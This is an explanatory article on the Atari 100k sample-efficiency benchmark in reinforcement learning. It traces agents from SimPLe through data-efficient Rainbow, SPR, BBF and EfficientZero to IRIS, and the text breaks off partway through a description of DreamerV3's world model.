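# The Atari 100k benchmark: learning Atari games from two hours of play

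## What is the Atari 100k benchmark, and how did SimPLe start it?

Atari 100k is a benchmark in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The program, called an agent, gets 100,000 decisions (about two hours of play) in each of 26 games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. Researchers then compare its scores with those of a human tester who practised each game for about as long. The benchmark is meant to measure sample efficiency, or how well an agent plays after a given amount of real play.

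*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) presented the deep Q-network, or DQN, a single algorithm that learned 49 Atari games from little more than the screen and the score. It reached more than 75% of a professional tester's level on 29 of them, but it needed about 38 days of play per game. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) tested what an agent could learn in two hours, and its budget and list of games became Atari 100k. The paper's own agent, SimPLe (Simulated Policy Learning), did nearly all of its practising inside a simulation of the game that it had built from recorded play.

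### Learning Pong from the screen

In Pong, a simple example, two paddles knock a ball back and forth, and a player who gets it past the other scores a point, up to 21. The agent receives the screen as an image of 210 by 160 pixels. A single image does not show which way the ball is moving, so agents usually receive the last four together. The agent then picks one of three actions; other games have as many as 18, according to *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015). The reward is the change in the score: +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost, and 0 the rest of the time. Nobody tells the agent what a paddle is or what the actions do.

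A policy is a rule for choosing actions from what is on the screen. The agent looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for a little less. DQN multiplies a reward by 0.99 for every step of delay, so a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of a point now. The value of a situation is the discounted total the agent can expect from there on, and Q(s, a) is that total if the agent starts by taking action a in situation s. In an example from Pong that Mnih and colleagues give, DQN estimates a value of around 0.7 for every action while the ball is on its way towards the agent's paddle. A moment later, the value of "up" is still high but that of "down" has dropped to −0.9, because moving down would now miss the ball and lose a point. An agent with accurate Q values needs no separate policy, since it can take the action with the highest Q value.

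Q-learning is a way of getting those numbers from experience. After each step the agent has the situation s, the action a, the reward r and the next situation s′. It computes a target,

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next, and it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) some way towards that target. A point won therefore raises the value of the situation just before it, then of the one before that, and so on backwards. In DQN a neural network computes the Q values. Most of the time the agent takes the best-rated action, and now and then it takes a random one in order to explore.

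DQN also stores its past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random batches drawn from it, so it can use each step of play in many updates. The batches are random because consecutive screens are nearly identical, and training on them in order tends to make the network unstable.

DQN is a model-free agent, which means it learns the value of actions from real steps and never predicts what the game will do next. An agent can instead train a world model, a network that predicts the next situation and reward from the current situation and an action. An agent with a world model can plan, which van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, define as using extra computation, without extra data, to improve predictions or behaviour. They add that the distinction between the two kinds of agent is not sharp, because replaying a stored step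 is like consulting a perfect model, except that the buffer only covers situations the agent has been in. A world model can in principle cover others.

### The rules and the human mark

An agent on Atari 100k chooses an action every four frames, and the game repeats it in between, so 100,000 steps are 400,000 frames. SimPLe's run was slightly longer. It collected 6,400 steps before its first round of training and 6,400 more in each of 15 rounds, for a total of 102,400 steps, or 409,600 frames. At 60 frames a second, that is about 114 minutes of play.

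The games come from the Arcade Learning Environment, a software package that lets programs play Atari games. Wang and colleagues tested on 57 of them. Kaiser and colleagues kept 26, and their stated rule was to include games on which either SimPLe or Rainbow, a strengthened descendant of DQN, scored better than random play within 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play. The suite therefore excludes, more or less by design, games on which neither agent beat random play in that time. They seem to have applied the rule loosely. Their appendix has scores for 36 games, and on Yars' Revenge, one of the ten they dropped, SimPLe averaged 5,664 against 3,121 for random play. They kept Private Eye, although SimPLe averaged 35 there and random play 27.

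The human score comes from one person, the professional games tester in the DQN paper. The tester used the same emulator as the agents, at normal speed and with the sound off, and could not pause, save or reload. After about two hours of practice on a game, the tester played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each, and the human score is the average of those episodes. The random baseline is a program that presses a random button ten times a second, roughly as fast as a person can press "fire". The reference numbers in use today match those Wang and colleagues printed, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses them and credits them to Mnih and colleagues.

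Raw scores run from tens of points in Pong to tens of thousands in Seaquest, so researchers convert them to a human-normalized score:

(agent score − random score) / (human score − random score).

Random play has a normalized score of 0, and the human tester has a score of 1. In Pong, random play scores −20.7 points, the tester scored 14.6, and SimPLe averaged 12.8, so SimPLe's normalized score is (12.8 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7) = 33.5 / 35.3, or about 0.95.

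Papers then summarize the 26 normalized scores in a single number, but they use different methods. The mean is the plain average over the games. The median is halfway between the two middle scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the scores of all runs on all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. The paper also uses the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of 1, with any score above 1 counted as 1.

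The choice between mean and median makes a large difference. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lists a mean of 0.443 for SimPLe and a median of only 0.144. About two fifths of that mean comes from two games, Krull and Crazy Climber, where SimPLe's human-normalized scores were above 2. The median has the opposite weakness, because an agent could score zero on nearly half of the games without changing it, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. The 0.443 is also slightly inflated. Kaiser and colleagues published results for two versions of SimPLe, one with longer training of the world model, and Ye and colleagues' table uses the better result for each game. On Krull the two versions scored 0.57 and 2.76, and using the higher score adds 0.08 to the mean.

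### How SimPLe works

SimPLe runs in a loop:

1. Play the real game for 6,400 steps, at random the first time, and store what happened.
2. Train a video-prediction network on everything stored so far.
3. Train a policy inside that network, treating its output as the game.
4. Go back to the real game with the new policy and collect another 6,400 steps.

The loop runs 15 times. One pass would rarely be enough, because random play is unlikely to reach every part of a game and a network cannot learn to predict parts missing from its recordings.

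The world model takes the last four frames and an action, and predicts the next frame and the reward. For every pixel, it gives a probability to each of 256 colour values. The training loss at each pixel is higher when the model gives the right colour a lower probability. Kaiser and colleagues clipped this loss at 0.03, so a pixel stops contributing to training once the right colour has more than 97% probability (−ln 0.97 ≈ 0.03). They found clipping crucial, and conjecture that it lets training focus on small things that matter. Without it, the network could keep making tiny improvements to the background, which fills most of an Atari screen, while neglecting the few pixels that make up the ball in Pong.

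A harder problem is that four frames do not always determine what comes next. In Kung Fu Master, a new group of opponents appears once the player clears the screen, and nothing visible shows which group it will be. A network that makes a single prediction tends to produce a blur of all the possibilities. SimPLe handles this with discrete latent bits. During training, a second network also receives the true next frame and encodes it as 128 zeros and ones, which the main network uses as a hint. An imagined game has no true next frame, so a third network learns to generate plausible bits, eight at a time. Different bits produce different opponents, each drawn sharply. Kaiser and colleagues first tried continuous numbers instead of bits, but the training loss then had to be balanced differently for each game, and the numbers sampled during imagined play could be unlike any used in training.

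The policy learns inside this model by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard model-free method that adjusts the policy directly, making actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. PPO needs many steps, and the world model can supply them without using any of the 100,000 steps allowed in the real game.

An imagined game lasts only about 50 steps, a little over three seconds of play, because the model's errors compound. Each predicted frame becomes input for the next prediction, so a small mistake soon produces a screen unlike anything in the real game, and a policy trained on such screens adapts to the errors instead of the real game. To reduce this problem, Kaiser and colleagues gradually replaced real input frames with the model's own predictions during its training, so that it practiced continuing from imperfect frames. SimPLe also drops the imagined game every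 50 steps and starts a new one from a real situation picked at random from its recordings, which spreads practice over all the parts of the game it has reached. When the team ran Seaquest with imagined games of 1,000 steps and without the random starts, the results were much worse. Games of 25 steps did about as well as games of 50, and games of 100 did slightly worse.

The rewards PPO receives in a short game leave out any consequence that comes after the last step. SimPLe compensates by adding the estimated value of the final situation to the last reward.

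Over the whole run, the policy takes 15.2 million steps in the imagined game and about 100,000 in the real one, a ratio of nearly 150 to one. The real steps are also used to train the policy, but they are too few to have much effect. The world model has about 74 million parameters and takes around 32 milliseconds per frame on the graphics processor the team used, while the Atari emulator takes about 0.4 milliseconds per step. At that speed, 15.2 million imagined steps take more than five days of computing, all to limit the agent's real play to two hours. This is not worthwhile for Atari itself, where real play takes so little computing, but it makes sense if the games stand in for tasks such as robotics, where real experience is slow and expensive.

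### What SimPLe achieved

Kaiser and colleagues counted how many real steps a model-free agent needed to match SimPLe's score at 100,000 steps. Rainbow needed at least twice as many on more than half of the games, and more than ten times as many on Freeway. PPO trained on the real game did even worse, taking about 10 million steps to catch up on some games. However, the team had tuned Rainbow for its results after a million steps, using only Pong, and had left PPO at its standard settings. Soon afterwards, a Rainbow retuned for the short budget matched SimPLe.

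The table shows average scores from Kaiser and colleagues for five of the games, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Game | SimPLe, 100,000 steps | Rainbow, 100,000 | Rainbow, 500,000 | PPO, 100,000 | PPO, 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 12.8 (17.2) | −19.5 (0.2) | 19.9 (0.4) | −20.5 (0.6) | −8.6 (14.9) |
| Freeway | 16.7 (15.7) | 0.1 (0.1) | 12.6 (15.4) | 8.0 (9.8) | 14.0 (11.5) |
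| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,480 (288) | 364 (20) | 1,558 (249) | 496 (380) | 306 (70) |
| Krull | 2,205 (777) | 2,979 (148) | 4,139 (336) | 3,750 (3,072) | 3,056 (1,156) |
| Bank Heist | 34 (29) | 35 (2) | 727 (198) | 16 (12) | 641 (353) |

Freeway shows SimPLe at its best. The player steers a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the far side. A chicken that moves at random rarely crosses because cars keep knocking it back. SimPLe built the few lucky crossings into its world model, where the policy could practise them repeatedly. But this did not work every time. In one run, the final policy moved the chicken to the second lane and waited there for a car to hit it. The team suspects that in some runs the policy settled into a habit too early, so the recordings stayed narrow and the model never learned what the upper part of the road looks like. In some of the model's predictions,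 the chicken vanished when it got that far.

These differences between runs are the main reservation about SimPLe's scores. The average of 12.8 in Pong comes from five runs with a median of 20.7, a best score of 21 and a standard deviation of 17.2. Those figures are only possible if four runs were close to perfect and the fifth, at about −18, had learned almost nothing. So the normalized score of 0.95, which suggests play just below the tester's level, doesn't match any of the five runs. SimPLe's best run beat the human score in six games. Kaiser and colleagues read this as a sign of how much a more consistent version might gain, which is fair, but someone training the agent once shouldn't expect a best-of-five score.

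The quality of the world model also varied from game to game. In Pong, Freeway and Breakout, it could predict every pixel correctly for up to 50 steps. Some of its errors did little harm, such as a Pong ball that occasionally split in two, but others were serious. In Battle Zone, the bullets are so small that they tended to disappear from the predictions, and in Private Eye, the model could not handle the jumps from one scene to another. Deliberate randomness was less of a problem. The team repeated the experiment with sticky actions, where the game ignores the agent's new choice a quarter of the time and repeats the previous action, and the results were similar on most games.

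SimPLe's lead also depended on the budget. It played poorly with 20,000 steps, and almost as well with 50,000 as with 100,000. Its scores kept rising up to 500,000 steps, but by then PPO, which learned only from the real game, had matched it. Kaiser and colleagues attributed SimPLe's lower maximum scores to limited exploration. When they took a policy that SimPLe had trained for 100,000 steps and continued training it with PPO in the real game, the earlier training helped at first, but the policy had almost stopped trying new actions, which limited what it could still learn.

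## How did agents without a world model reach the human score?

SimPLe's lead over model-free agents lasted only a few months. In 2019, van Hasselt and colleagues adjusted Rainbow's settings for the two-hour budget, and this data-efficient Rainbow matched SimPLe without predicting frames. Model-free agents kept improving, and in 2023 one called BBF reached an interquartile mean (IQM) of 1.045, just above the human tester's score of 1. Much of the progress came from training more on each recorded step and preventing the extra training from hurting performance.

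### Retuning Rainbow

Rainbow adds six improvements to DQN, one of which is the n-step return. DQN's target contains one real reward and then relies on the agent's own estimate of what follows. An n-step target first adds up n real rewards:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ · max Q(sₙ, a),

where sₙ is the situation n steps later. With n = 20, a point won 20 steps from now can raise the value of the current situation in a single update. One-step targets have to pass it back one situation at a time.

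Rainbow's usual settings suit 50 million steps of play. With a budget of 100,000, an agent using them would play 20,000 steps before its first update and then make only 20,000 updates. Van Hasselt and colleagues changed the following:

| Setting | Rainbow | Data-efficient Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of play per update | 4 | 1 |
| n in the n-step return | 3 | 20 |
| Steps before training starts | 20,000 | 1,600 |
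| Convolutional layers | 3 | 2 |
| Units in the hidden layer | 512 | 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000625 | 0.0001 |

Data-efficient Rainbow makes nearly 100,000 updates, each on a batch of 32 stored steps, so it draws each step from the buffer about 32 times on average. The total is about 3.2 million draws, roughly a fifth of the number of imagined steps in SimPLe's training.

Van Hasselt and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect replay to do well. Replay already works like a perfect model of the recorded situations. A learned model that predicts what followed the same situations and actions can at best reproduce what was recorded. If it makes mistakes, it should do no better than replay, and it usually takes more computing.

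Learning from a model could also work worse than learning from a replay buffer. For a simple linear form of value learning, van Hasselt and colleagues proved that training on samples drawn evenly from the buffer is stable, but that training on a learned model's predictions can make the values grow without limit. This can happen because the model may predict situations that aren't in the buffer. The values of those situations are used to compute the training targets, but no update corrects them directly.

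The theory doesn't fully apply to either agent. SimPLe's imagined games run for 50 steps, so they reach situations that weren't recorded, and Rainbow draws some stored steps more often than others. The Atari results are better evidence. Data-efficient Rainbow matched SimPLe's median after 70,000 steps, and its median was about 25% higher after 100,000. It outscored SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games by the team's count, although their table of scores shows 16.

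Kaiser and colleagues replied that this comparison used the scores from SimPLe's first preprint, which they had since improved. On Ms. Pac-Man, for example, SimPLe's score had risen from 763 to 1,480, passing data-efficient Rainbow's 1,204. With the improved scores, they counted 13 wins each for SimPLe and data-efficient Rainbow, and the same split between SimPLe and OTRainbow, a similar retuning by Kacper Kielak.

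Data-efficient Rainbow has the higher median score (0.161 against 0.144) and SimPLe the higher mean (0.443 against 0.285), so neither clearly scored better. But Rainbow was much faster to train. Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, put one run of an early version of SimPLe at about 500 hours on a graphics processor, and one run of their retuned Rainbow at 1.4 hours.

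Van Hasselt and colleagues also tested which changes mattered. Going back to one update every four steps lowered scores more than cutting n from 20 to 5, while n = 10 and n = 20 gave similar results. Scores were still significantly lower when they made one update every four steps on a batch of 128, which replays just as many stored steps in total, so the number of updates mattered, not only the amount of data in them.

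### CURL, DrQ and SPR

Most steps in an Atari game earn no reward, so the score alone gives the network little to learn from. A self-supervised loss adds a training signal from the screens. *CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) added such a loss to data-efficient Rainbow.

CURL makes two random crops of every observation in a batch. The agent's network encodes one crop as a list of numbers, q, and a slowly updated copy of the network encodes the other as k. The contrastive loss trains the network to recognize which of the 32 codes k in the batch comes from the same observation as q:

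−log [ exp(qᵀWk₊) / Σᵢ exp(qᵀWkᵢ) ],

where k₊ is the matching code, W is a learned matrix, and the sum runs over all 32 codes. The Q-learning part of the agent uses the same encoder, so it benefits from any useful features that this matching produces.

Srinivas and colleagues kept all of data-efficient Rainbow's settings to isolate what CURL added. The median rose from 0.161 to 0.175 and the mean from 0.285 to 0.381. They reported better scores on 19 games, but their table shows 18. CURL adds cropping as well as the loss, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The team also cut the weight of the loss from 1 to 0.05 on four games, although Atari researchers normally use the same settings for every game. When Agarwal and colleagues later ran both agents 100 times per game, CURL scored lower, with an IQM of 0.113 compared with 0.183 for data-efficient Rainbow.

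DrQ, introduced in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus, 2020), shifts each screen by up to four pixels whenever the agent draws it from the buffer, and adds no extra loss. A small shift should not change the value of any action, so the network trains on many versions of one situation with the same correct action values and can't simply memorize exact pixels. The full method also averages the target over several shifted copies of the next screen, and the training error over several shifted copies of the current one.

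For Atari, Kostrikov and colleagues set both numbers of copies to one, which turns off the averaging. Their Atari result therefore measures only the effect of shifting the images and slightly varying their brightness. These changes raised the median of an improved DQN from 0.058 to 0.268 and increased its score on 24 of the 26 games. The evidence for averaging comes from simulated control tasks, where it improved results further.

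SPR (Self-Predictive Representations), the agent that Schwarzer and colleagues introduced, learns to predict its own future codes. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the current screens into a compact code.
2. A small network takes this code and the action, and predicts the next code. It repeats this for up to five steps, using the actions the agent actually took.
3. The encoder also processes the real screens from those five steps.
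4. The loss is lower the more closely the predicted codes point in the same direction as the real ones.

Giving every screen the same code would make this task trivial. To discourage that, SPR treats the codes of the real screens as fixed targets, so training cannot adjust them to make prediction easier. Without this, the median fell from 0.415 to 0.278. SPR still counts as model-free because it doesn't use its predictions to plan or to generate experience.

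The table shows what each addition did to the median human-normalized score. "Image changes" means random shifts and changes in brightness.

| Addition | Without | With | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and contrastive loss, on data-efficient Rainbow | 0.161 | 0.175 | Srinivas and colleagues |
| Image changes, on an improved DQN | 0.058 | 0.268 | Kostrikov and colleagues |
| Image changes, on Rainbow | 0.204 | 0.346 | Schwarzer and colleagues |
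| Contrastive loss like CURL's, on Rainbow with image changes | 0.346 | 0.200 | Schwarzer and colleagues |
| SPR's loss, on Rainbow without image changes | 0.204 | 0.307 | Schwarzer and colleagues |
| SPR's loss, on Rainbow with image changes | 0.346 | 0.415 | Schwarzer and colleagues |

Changing the images helped both agents a great deal, but adding a contrastive loss on top of that lowered the median. SPR's loss helped with or without image changes, but it raised the median only when it predicted several steps ahead. A version that predicted one step had a median of 0.301, and a version that only matched two views of the same screen had 0.271, both below the 0.346 of Rainbow with no extra loss. Both versions had higher means than Rainbow (0.570 and 0.507, against 0.480), but the full five-step version had the highest, at 0.704.

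### Why more updates used to fail

The replay ratio is the number of updates per step. Raising it from one update every four steps to one every step had helped a lot, and SPR had already raised it to 2. Beyond that, agents tended to get worse. In control tasks, Kostrikov and colleagues compared one update on a large batch with four updates on batches a quarter of the size. Without shifted images, the four updates led to worse overfitting on some tasks.

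Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) traced the problem to the start of training in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent's early steps are few and come from poor play, but it trains on them more than on any others. If data-efficient Rainbow drew evenly from its buffer, it would train on a step recorded at time t about 32 × ln(100,000 / t) times by the end of the run. That is about 22 times for a step from the middle of the run and about 130 times for each of the first 1,600 steps. An agent that overfits to these early steps keeps playing badly and so collects more poor data.

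To test an extreme case, the team trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. After the first 100 steps, they made 100,000 updates on those steps alone and then continued as normal. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million more steps.

In another experiment, they trained an agent with nine updates per step, and it did badly. They then gave its recordings to a new agent with random weights, which learned quickly. So the recordings were good enough, but the old network could no longer learn from them.

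This suggests replacing part of the network while keeping the recordings. Every 20,000 steps, Nikishin and colleagues gave the last of SPR's five layers new random weights. With the best replay ratio and n for each version, the IQM rose from 0.380 to 0.478 and the mean from 0.578 to 0.911. At four updates per step, the improvement was over 40%. Resets also helped more with long returns, by up to 40% at n = 20 and not at all at n = 3, which fits the idea that noisier targets are easier to overfit. Emptying the replay buffer at each reset was very harmful.

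According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), recent work has moved away from early overfitting as the cause and towards changes that can be measured inside the network. These include neurons that stop responding to any input, weights that keep growing, and features that become copies or combinations of one another. The experiment with the borrowed recordings fits either explanation, because it shows that the old network had lost its ability to learn but not how.

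D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues took resets further in 2023 with an agent called SR-SPR. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, describe how it works. At each reset, the later layers get completely new random weights, while the convolutional layers, which process the image, move 20% of the way towards random ones:

new weights = 0.8 × old weights + 0.2 × random weights.

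The convolutional layers therefore keep most of what they have learned about the screen. With these resets, D'Oro and colleagues could raise the replay ratio to 16 without losing performance, and SR-SPR reached an IQM of 0.631.

### BBF

BBF, short for "Bigger, Better, Faster", is a modified SR-SPR with a much larger network. SPR's encoder had the same three convolutional layers as the DQN of 2015. BBF uses a 15-layer residual network, in which shortcuts carry signals past groups of layers, and makes every layer four times as wide as usual.

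BBF makes eight updates per step, or 800,000 in a run. With batches of 32, it samples each step about 256 times on average, eight times as often as data-efficient Rainbow. It resets every 40,000 updates, so a run has 20 cycles, each covering 5,000 steps or about five and a half minutes of play. Its resets are also stronger than SR-SPR's, moving the convolutional layers 50% of the way towards random weights.

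Two settings change within each cycle. Over the first 10,000 updates after a reset, n falls from 10 to 3 and then stays there. Long returns speed up learning but leave larger final errors, so BBF uses them at the start, when the reset has erased much of what the network learned, and then switches to short ones to refine its values. The discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997 on the same schedule, so a reward 100 steps away is worth about 0.05 of its full value at first and 0.74 later.

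BBF also uses weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero at every update. It keeps SPR's loss and SR-SPR's target network, a slowly changing copy of the main network that supplies the value estimates for the training targets. It drops Rainbow's noisy networks, which add random noise to the weights to make the agent explore. They made no significant difference to BBF's scores and used a lot of memory and computation.

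Schwarzer and colleagues tested the design by removing or changing one component at a time, with 15 runs per game. Scores fell when they removed the resets or went back to SR-SPR's gentler ones, when they held n at 3 or at 10, and when they fixed the discount factor. Weight decay helped more at a replay ratio of 8 than at 2. The target network had made only a modest difference to SR-SPR, but BBF needed it at every replay ratio. These tests show that BBF depends on each part when the others are in place, but not how much any one of them would add to SR-SPR by itself.

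Removing SPR's loss also lowered the scores substantially. This seems to contradict Li, Shang, Das and Ryoo, who argued in a 2022 paper that self-supervised losses do not improve reinforcement learning from pixels. The type of loss may explain part of the disagreement, since the contrastive loss and SPR's loss affected the same Rainbow very differently. EfficientZero, an agent that plans with a world model, trains with a loss very similar to SPR's.

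The larger network did not help without the other changes. When the BBF team widened SR-SPR's network, its scores peaked at one to two times the normal width and then collapsed, whether the network used the old three-layer design or the residual one. BBF kept improving up to four times the normal width and did about equally well at eight. The wider SR-SPR networks matched their training targets more closely than the narrow ones but played worse, as one would expect from overfitting. Weights also grew larger in the wider networks, but this happened in BBF too, so larger weights alone cannot explain SR-SPR's collapse.

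## What does a learned world model add?

In 2021, two years before BBF, EfficientZero became the first agent to beat the human tester's score on average, using a world model. An agent can use such a model in two ways. It can search ahead from the current situation and compare where different actions lead, as EfficientZero does. It can also train a policy on imagined play, as SimPLe and the later agents IRIS and DreamerV3 do, and the finished policy then plays without looking ahead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this second use background planning.

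### MuZero and tree search

EfficientZero is a modified version of MuZero, which DeepMind researchers published in 2020. Its predecessor AlphaZero had mastered Go, chess and shogi by searching through possible moves, but it needed the rules of the game to work out the position after each move. MuZero learns a substitute for the rules. It consists of four functions, all neural networks:

- The representation function turns the latest screens into an internal state, a compact block of numbers.
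- The dynamics function takes an internal state and an action, and predicts the next internal state and the reward.
- The policy function gives each action a probability.
- The value function estimates the value of an internal state.

MuZero trains its model only to predict rewards, values and action choices. The model doesn't predict pixels, so its internal state can leave out anything that doesn't affect the score.

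Before each action, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of imagined futures one state at a time. EfficientZero repeats the following steps 50 times per action:

1. Start at the current state s and choose the action a with the highest value of Q(s, a) + 1.25 · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)). Continue in the same way from each state this leads to, until the search reaches an action it has not yet tried there.
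2. Predict the result of that action with the dynamics function, and estimate what follows with the value function.
3. Use the result to update the average value Q of every action along the path.

P(s, a) is the policy's probability for the action, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it in that state, and N(s) is the total for all actions there. (The full formula has another term, but it is negligible with only 50 repetitions.) The part after Q is a bonus, which is larger for actions that have a high probability under the policy or that the search has rarely tried. Suppose that in Pong the search has tried "up" eight times, "stay" once and "down" never, and that the policy gives them probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. The bonus is then 0.25 for "up" and 0.75 for "down". EfficientZero scales Q to between 0 and 1, so the search will choose "down" over "up" unless the estimated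 value of "down" is more than 0.5 lower.

The agent then favours the actions that the search tried most often. MuZero also trains its policy function on these counts, so the function learns to propose immediately what the search took 50 repetitions to find, and the next search starts from better proposals. MuZero can also search old situations from the replay buffer again with its latest networks, which produces better targets without any new play.

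However, search was not enough when the agent had only two hours of play. When Ye and colleagues ran MuZero on Atari 100k, its mean score was 0.562, below the 0.704 of SPR, which does not search.

### EfficientZero's three additions

Ye and colleagues thought MuZero's model had too little to learn from, since a reward is a single number and usually zero. In EfficientZero, they added a consistency loss, very similar to SPR's, which pulls each predicted internal state towards the one the representation function computes from the real screen. Unlike SPR, EfficientZero also uses its predictions for search.

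To see what the loss changed, the team froze trained networks and trained a decoder to redraw the screen from the internal state. The decoder could redraw the current screen whether or not the agent had trained with the loss, but it could redraw screens from predicted states only if the agent had. Without the loss, the predicted states had drifted away from those that real screens produce, so the search was using states that carried little information about the game.

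Random shifts of the image had helped Rainbow a great deal, but they helped EfficientZero less. In a test on eight games, the full version of EfficientZero scored 389 on Breakout, compared with 365 without the shifts and 12 without the consistency loss.

The second addition is the value prefix. In Pong, it is easy to predict that a missed ball will soon lose the player a point, but hard to predict the exact step when this will happen. The search only needs the sum of the rewards along a path, so EfficientZero predicts that sum directly. A small recurrent network takes the predicted states in order and outputs the total so far. In a test on 100,000 recorded steps of Pong, predicting each reward separately fitted the training data better, but predicting the sum gave a much smaller error on new data five steps ahead.

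In Ye and colleagues' experiments, removing the value prefix cut the Q*bert score by more than half, from 13,782 to 6,360, but lowered the Pong score only from 20.1 to 16.8. These results do not support their suggestion that the value prefix matters more in games with rare rewards, such as Pong, than in games with frequent ones, such as Q*bert.

The third addition corrects targets computed from old data. The real rewards in an n-step return date from when the agent recorded them, perhaps with a much worse policy than it has now. EfficientZero therefore uses fewer real rewards from older recordings, and then runs a new search with the current networks to estimate the rest:

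target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹rₗ + γˡ · V_search(sₗ),

where l is at most 5 and shrinks with the age of the recording, sₗ is the situation l steps later, and V_search is the average value that the new search finds there. In Up N Down, a driving game, this cut the average error of the values from 0.657 to 0.569 for steps recorded early in training, and from 0.441 to 0.397 for the latest ones.

Most of the benefit seems to come from using fewer old rewards, which does not require a world model. In the eight-game test, leaving out the new search changed the score by less than 7% in six games but lowered it by more than a quarter in Pong and Seaquest. Always using five real rewards hurt more, cutting the Up N Down score from 10,238 to 4,772.

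The table shows what happened over all 26 games when the team removed one addition at a time.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| Without the consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| Without the value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| Without the correction for old data | 1.475 | 0.836 |
| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |

The consistency loss mattered most. The three drops in the mean add up to 1.99, more than the 1.38 that separates EfficientZero from MuZero, so the effects of the additions must partly depend on one another. The table doesn't show how much search contributes, because every version in it uses search.

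*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the agent to continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, and changed how it searches. On Atari, the new search picks up to eight candidate actions at random, favouring those with a high probability under the policy. It tries them all, then concentrates on the more promising ones. If its value estimates are accurate, the action it chooses is on average at least as good as one drawn from the policy, even after a short search. This let the team cut the number of repetitions from 50 to 16.

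EfficientZero V2 also relies more on search for its value targets. For older recordings, it ignores the real rewards and uses the average value from a new search. That only works if the model is accurate, so the agent keeps ordinary multi-step targets for the first 40,000 training steps and for its most recent 20,000 steps of play. It scored higher than the original EfficientZero in 21 of the 26 games, but scored 0 in Freeway, where the original scored 21.8. The team tested the individual changes mainly on control tasks and on only three Atari games, so it is hard to tell which changes raised the Atari scores.

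### IRIS and DreamerV3

SimPLe trained its policy in a video-prediction network. IRIS, which Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022) introduced in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, does the same with a method borrowed from language models. It first turns each screen into 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512, much as a language model splits text into pieces of words. An encoder converts the screen into 16 lists of numbers and replaces each with the closest of 512 learned lists. A decoder turns the tokens back into a picture. Each token takes 9 bits, so a screen takes 144, compared with about 98,000 for the 64-by-64 colour image IRIS starts from.

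A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then reads the tokens and actions from up to 20 steps. It predicts the reward, whether the game ends, and the next screen's tokens, which it samples one at a time. This sampling lets it produce several futures from the same screen. In Kung Fu Master, for example, it generates different groups of opponents, each drawn clearly. SimPLe needed its latent bits to do this.

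IRIS trains its policy only on imagined games, each starting from a recorded screen and lasting up to 20 steps. With the published settings, this is as many as 140 million imagined steps, about nine times SimPLe's total. The policy takes the decoder's pictures as input, so in the real game IRIS also passes every screen through the encoder and decoder first.

Sixteen tokens are not always enough to redraw a screen correctly. In Alien, the redrawn screen often lacks the player. With 64 tokens per screen, the score rose from 53 to 283 in Bank Heist and from 854 to 1,890 in Asterix. In Alien it rose only from 420 to 570, although the screens were now redrawn correctly, so poor pictures were not the main obstacle in that game.

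IRIS also has what Micheli and colleagues call a double exploration problem. The agent has to reach a new part of the game in real play before the model can learn it, and the policy then has to find it again in imagined play. To finish the first level of Frostbite, the player must build an igloo and go back to it, which rarely happens by chance. The model never learned the later levels properly, and IRIS scored 259, while SPR scored 1,171. In Krull, where the agent moves between stages more often, IRIS scored 6,616 and SPR scored 3,682.

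Freeway is an extreme case, because a policy trained in a model cannot learn to seek a reward that the agent has never received. Micheli and colleagues made the policy much less random for this one game, so that it would sometimes keep moving up long enough to cross the road. IRIS then scored 31, while DreamerV3, which had no special setting for Freeway, scored 0.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, built DreamerV3 to work on many kinds of task without retuning. An updated account, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), appeared in Nature. Its world model keeps a recurrent state h, which serves as a memory of what has happened, and a discrete code z, which describes the current screen. At each step, it does the following:

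1. It computes the new h from the previous h, z and action.
2. It predicts z from h alone.
3. If there is a real screen, it computes z from h and the screen. In imagined play, it uses the prediction instead.
4. It predicts the reward, and whether the game continues, from h and z.

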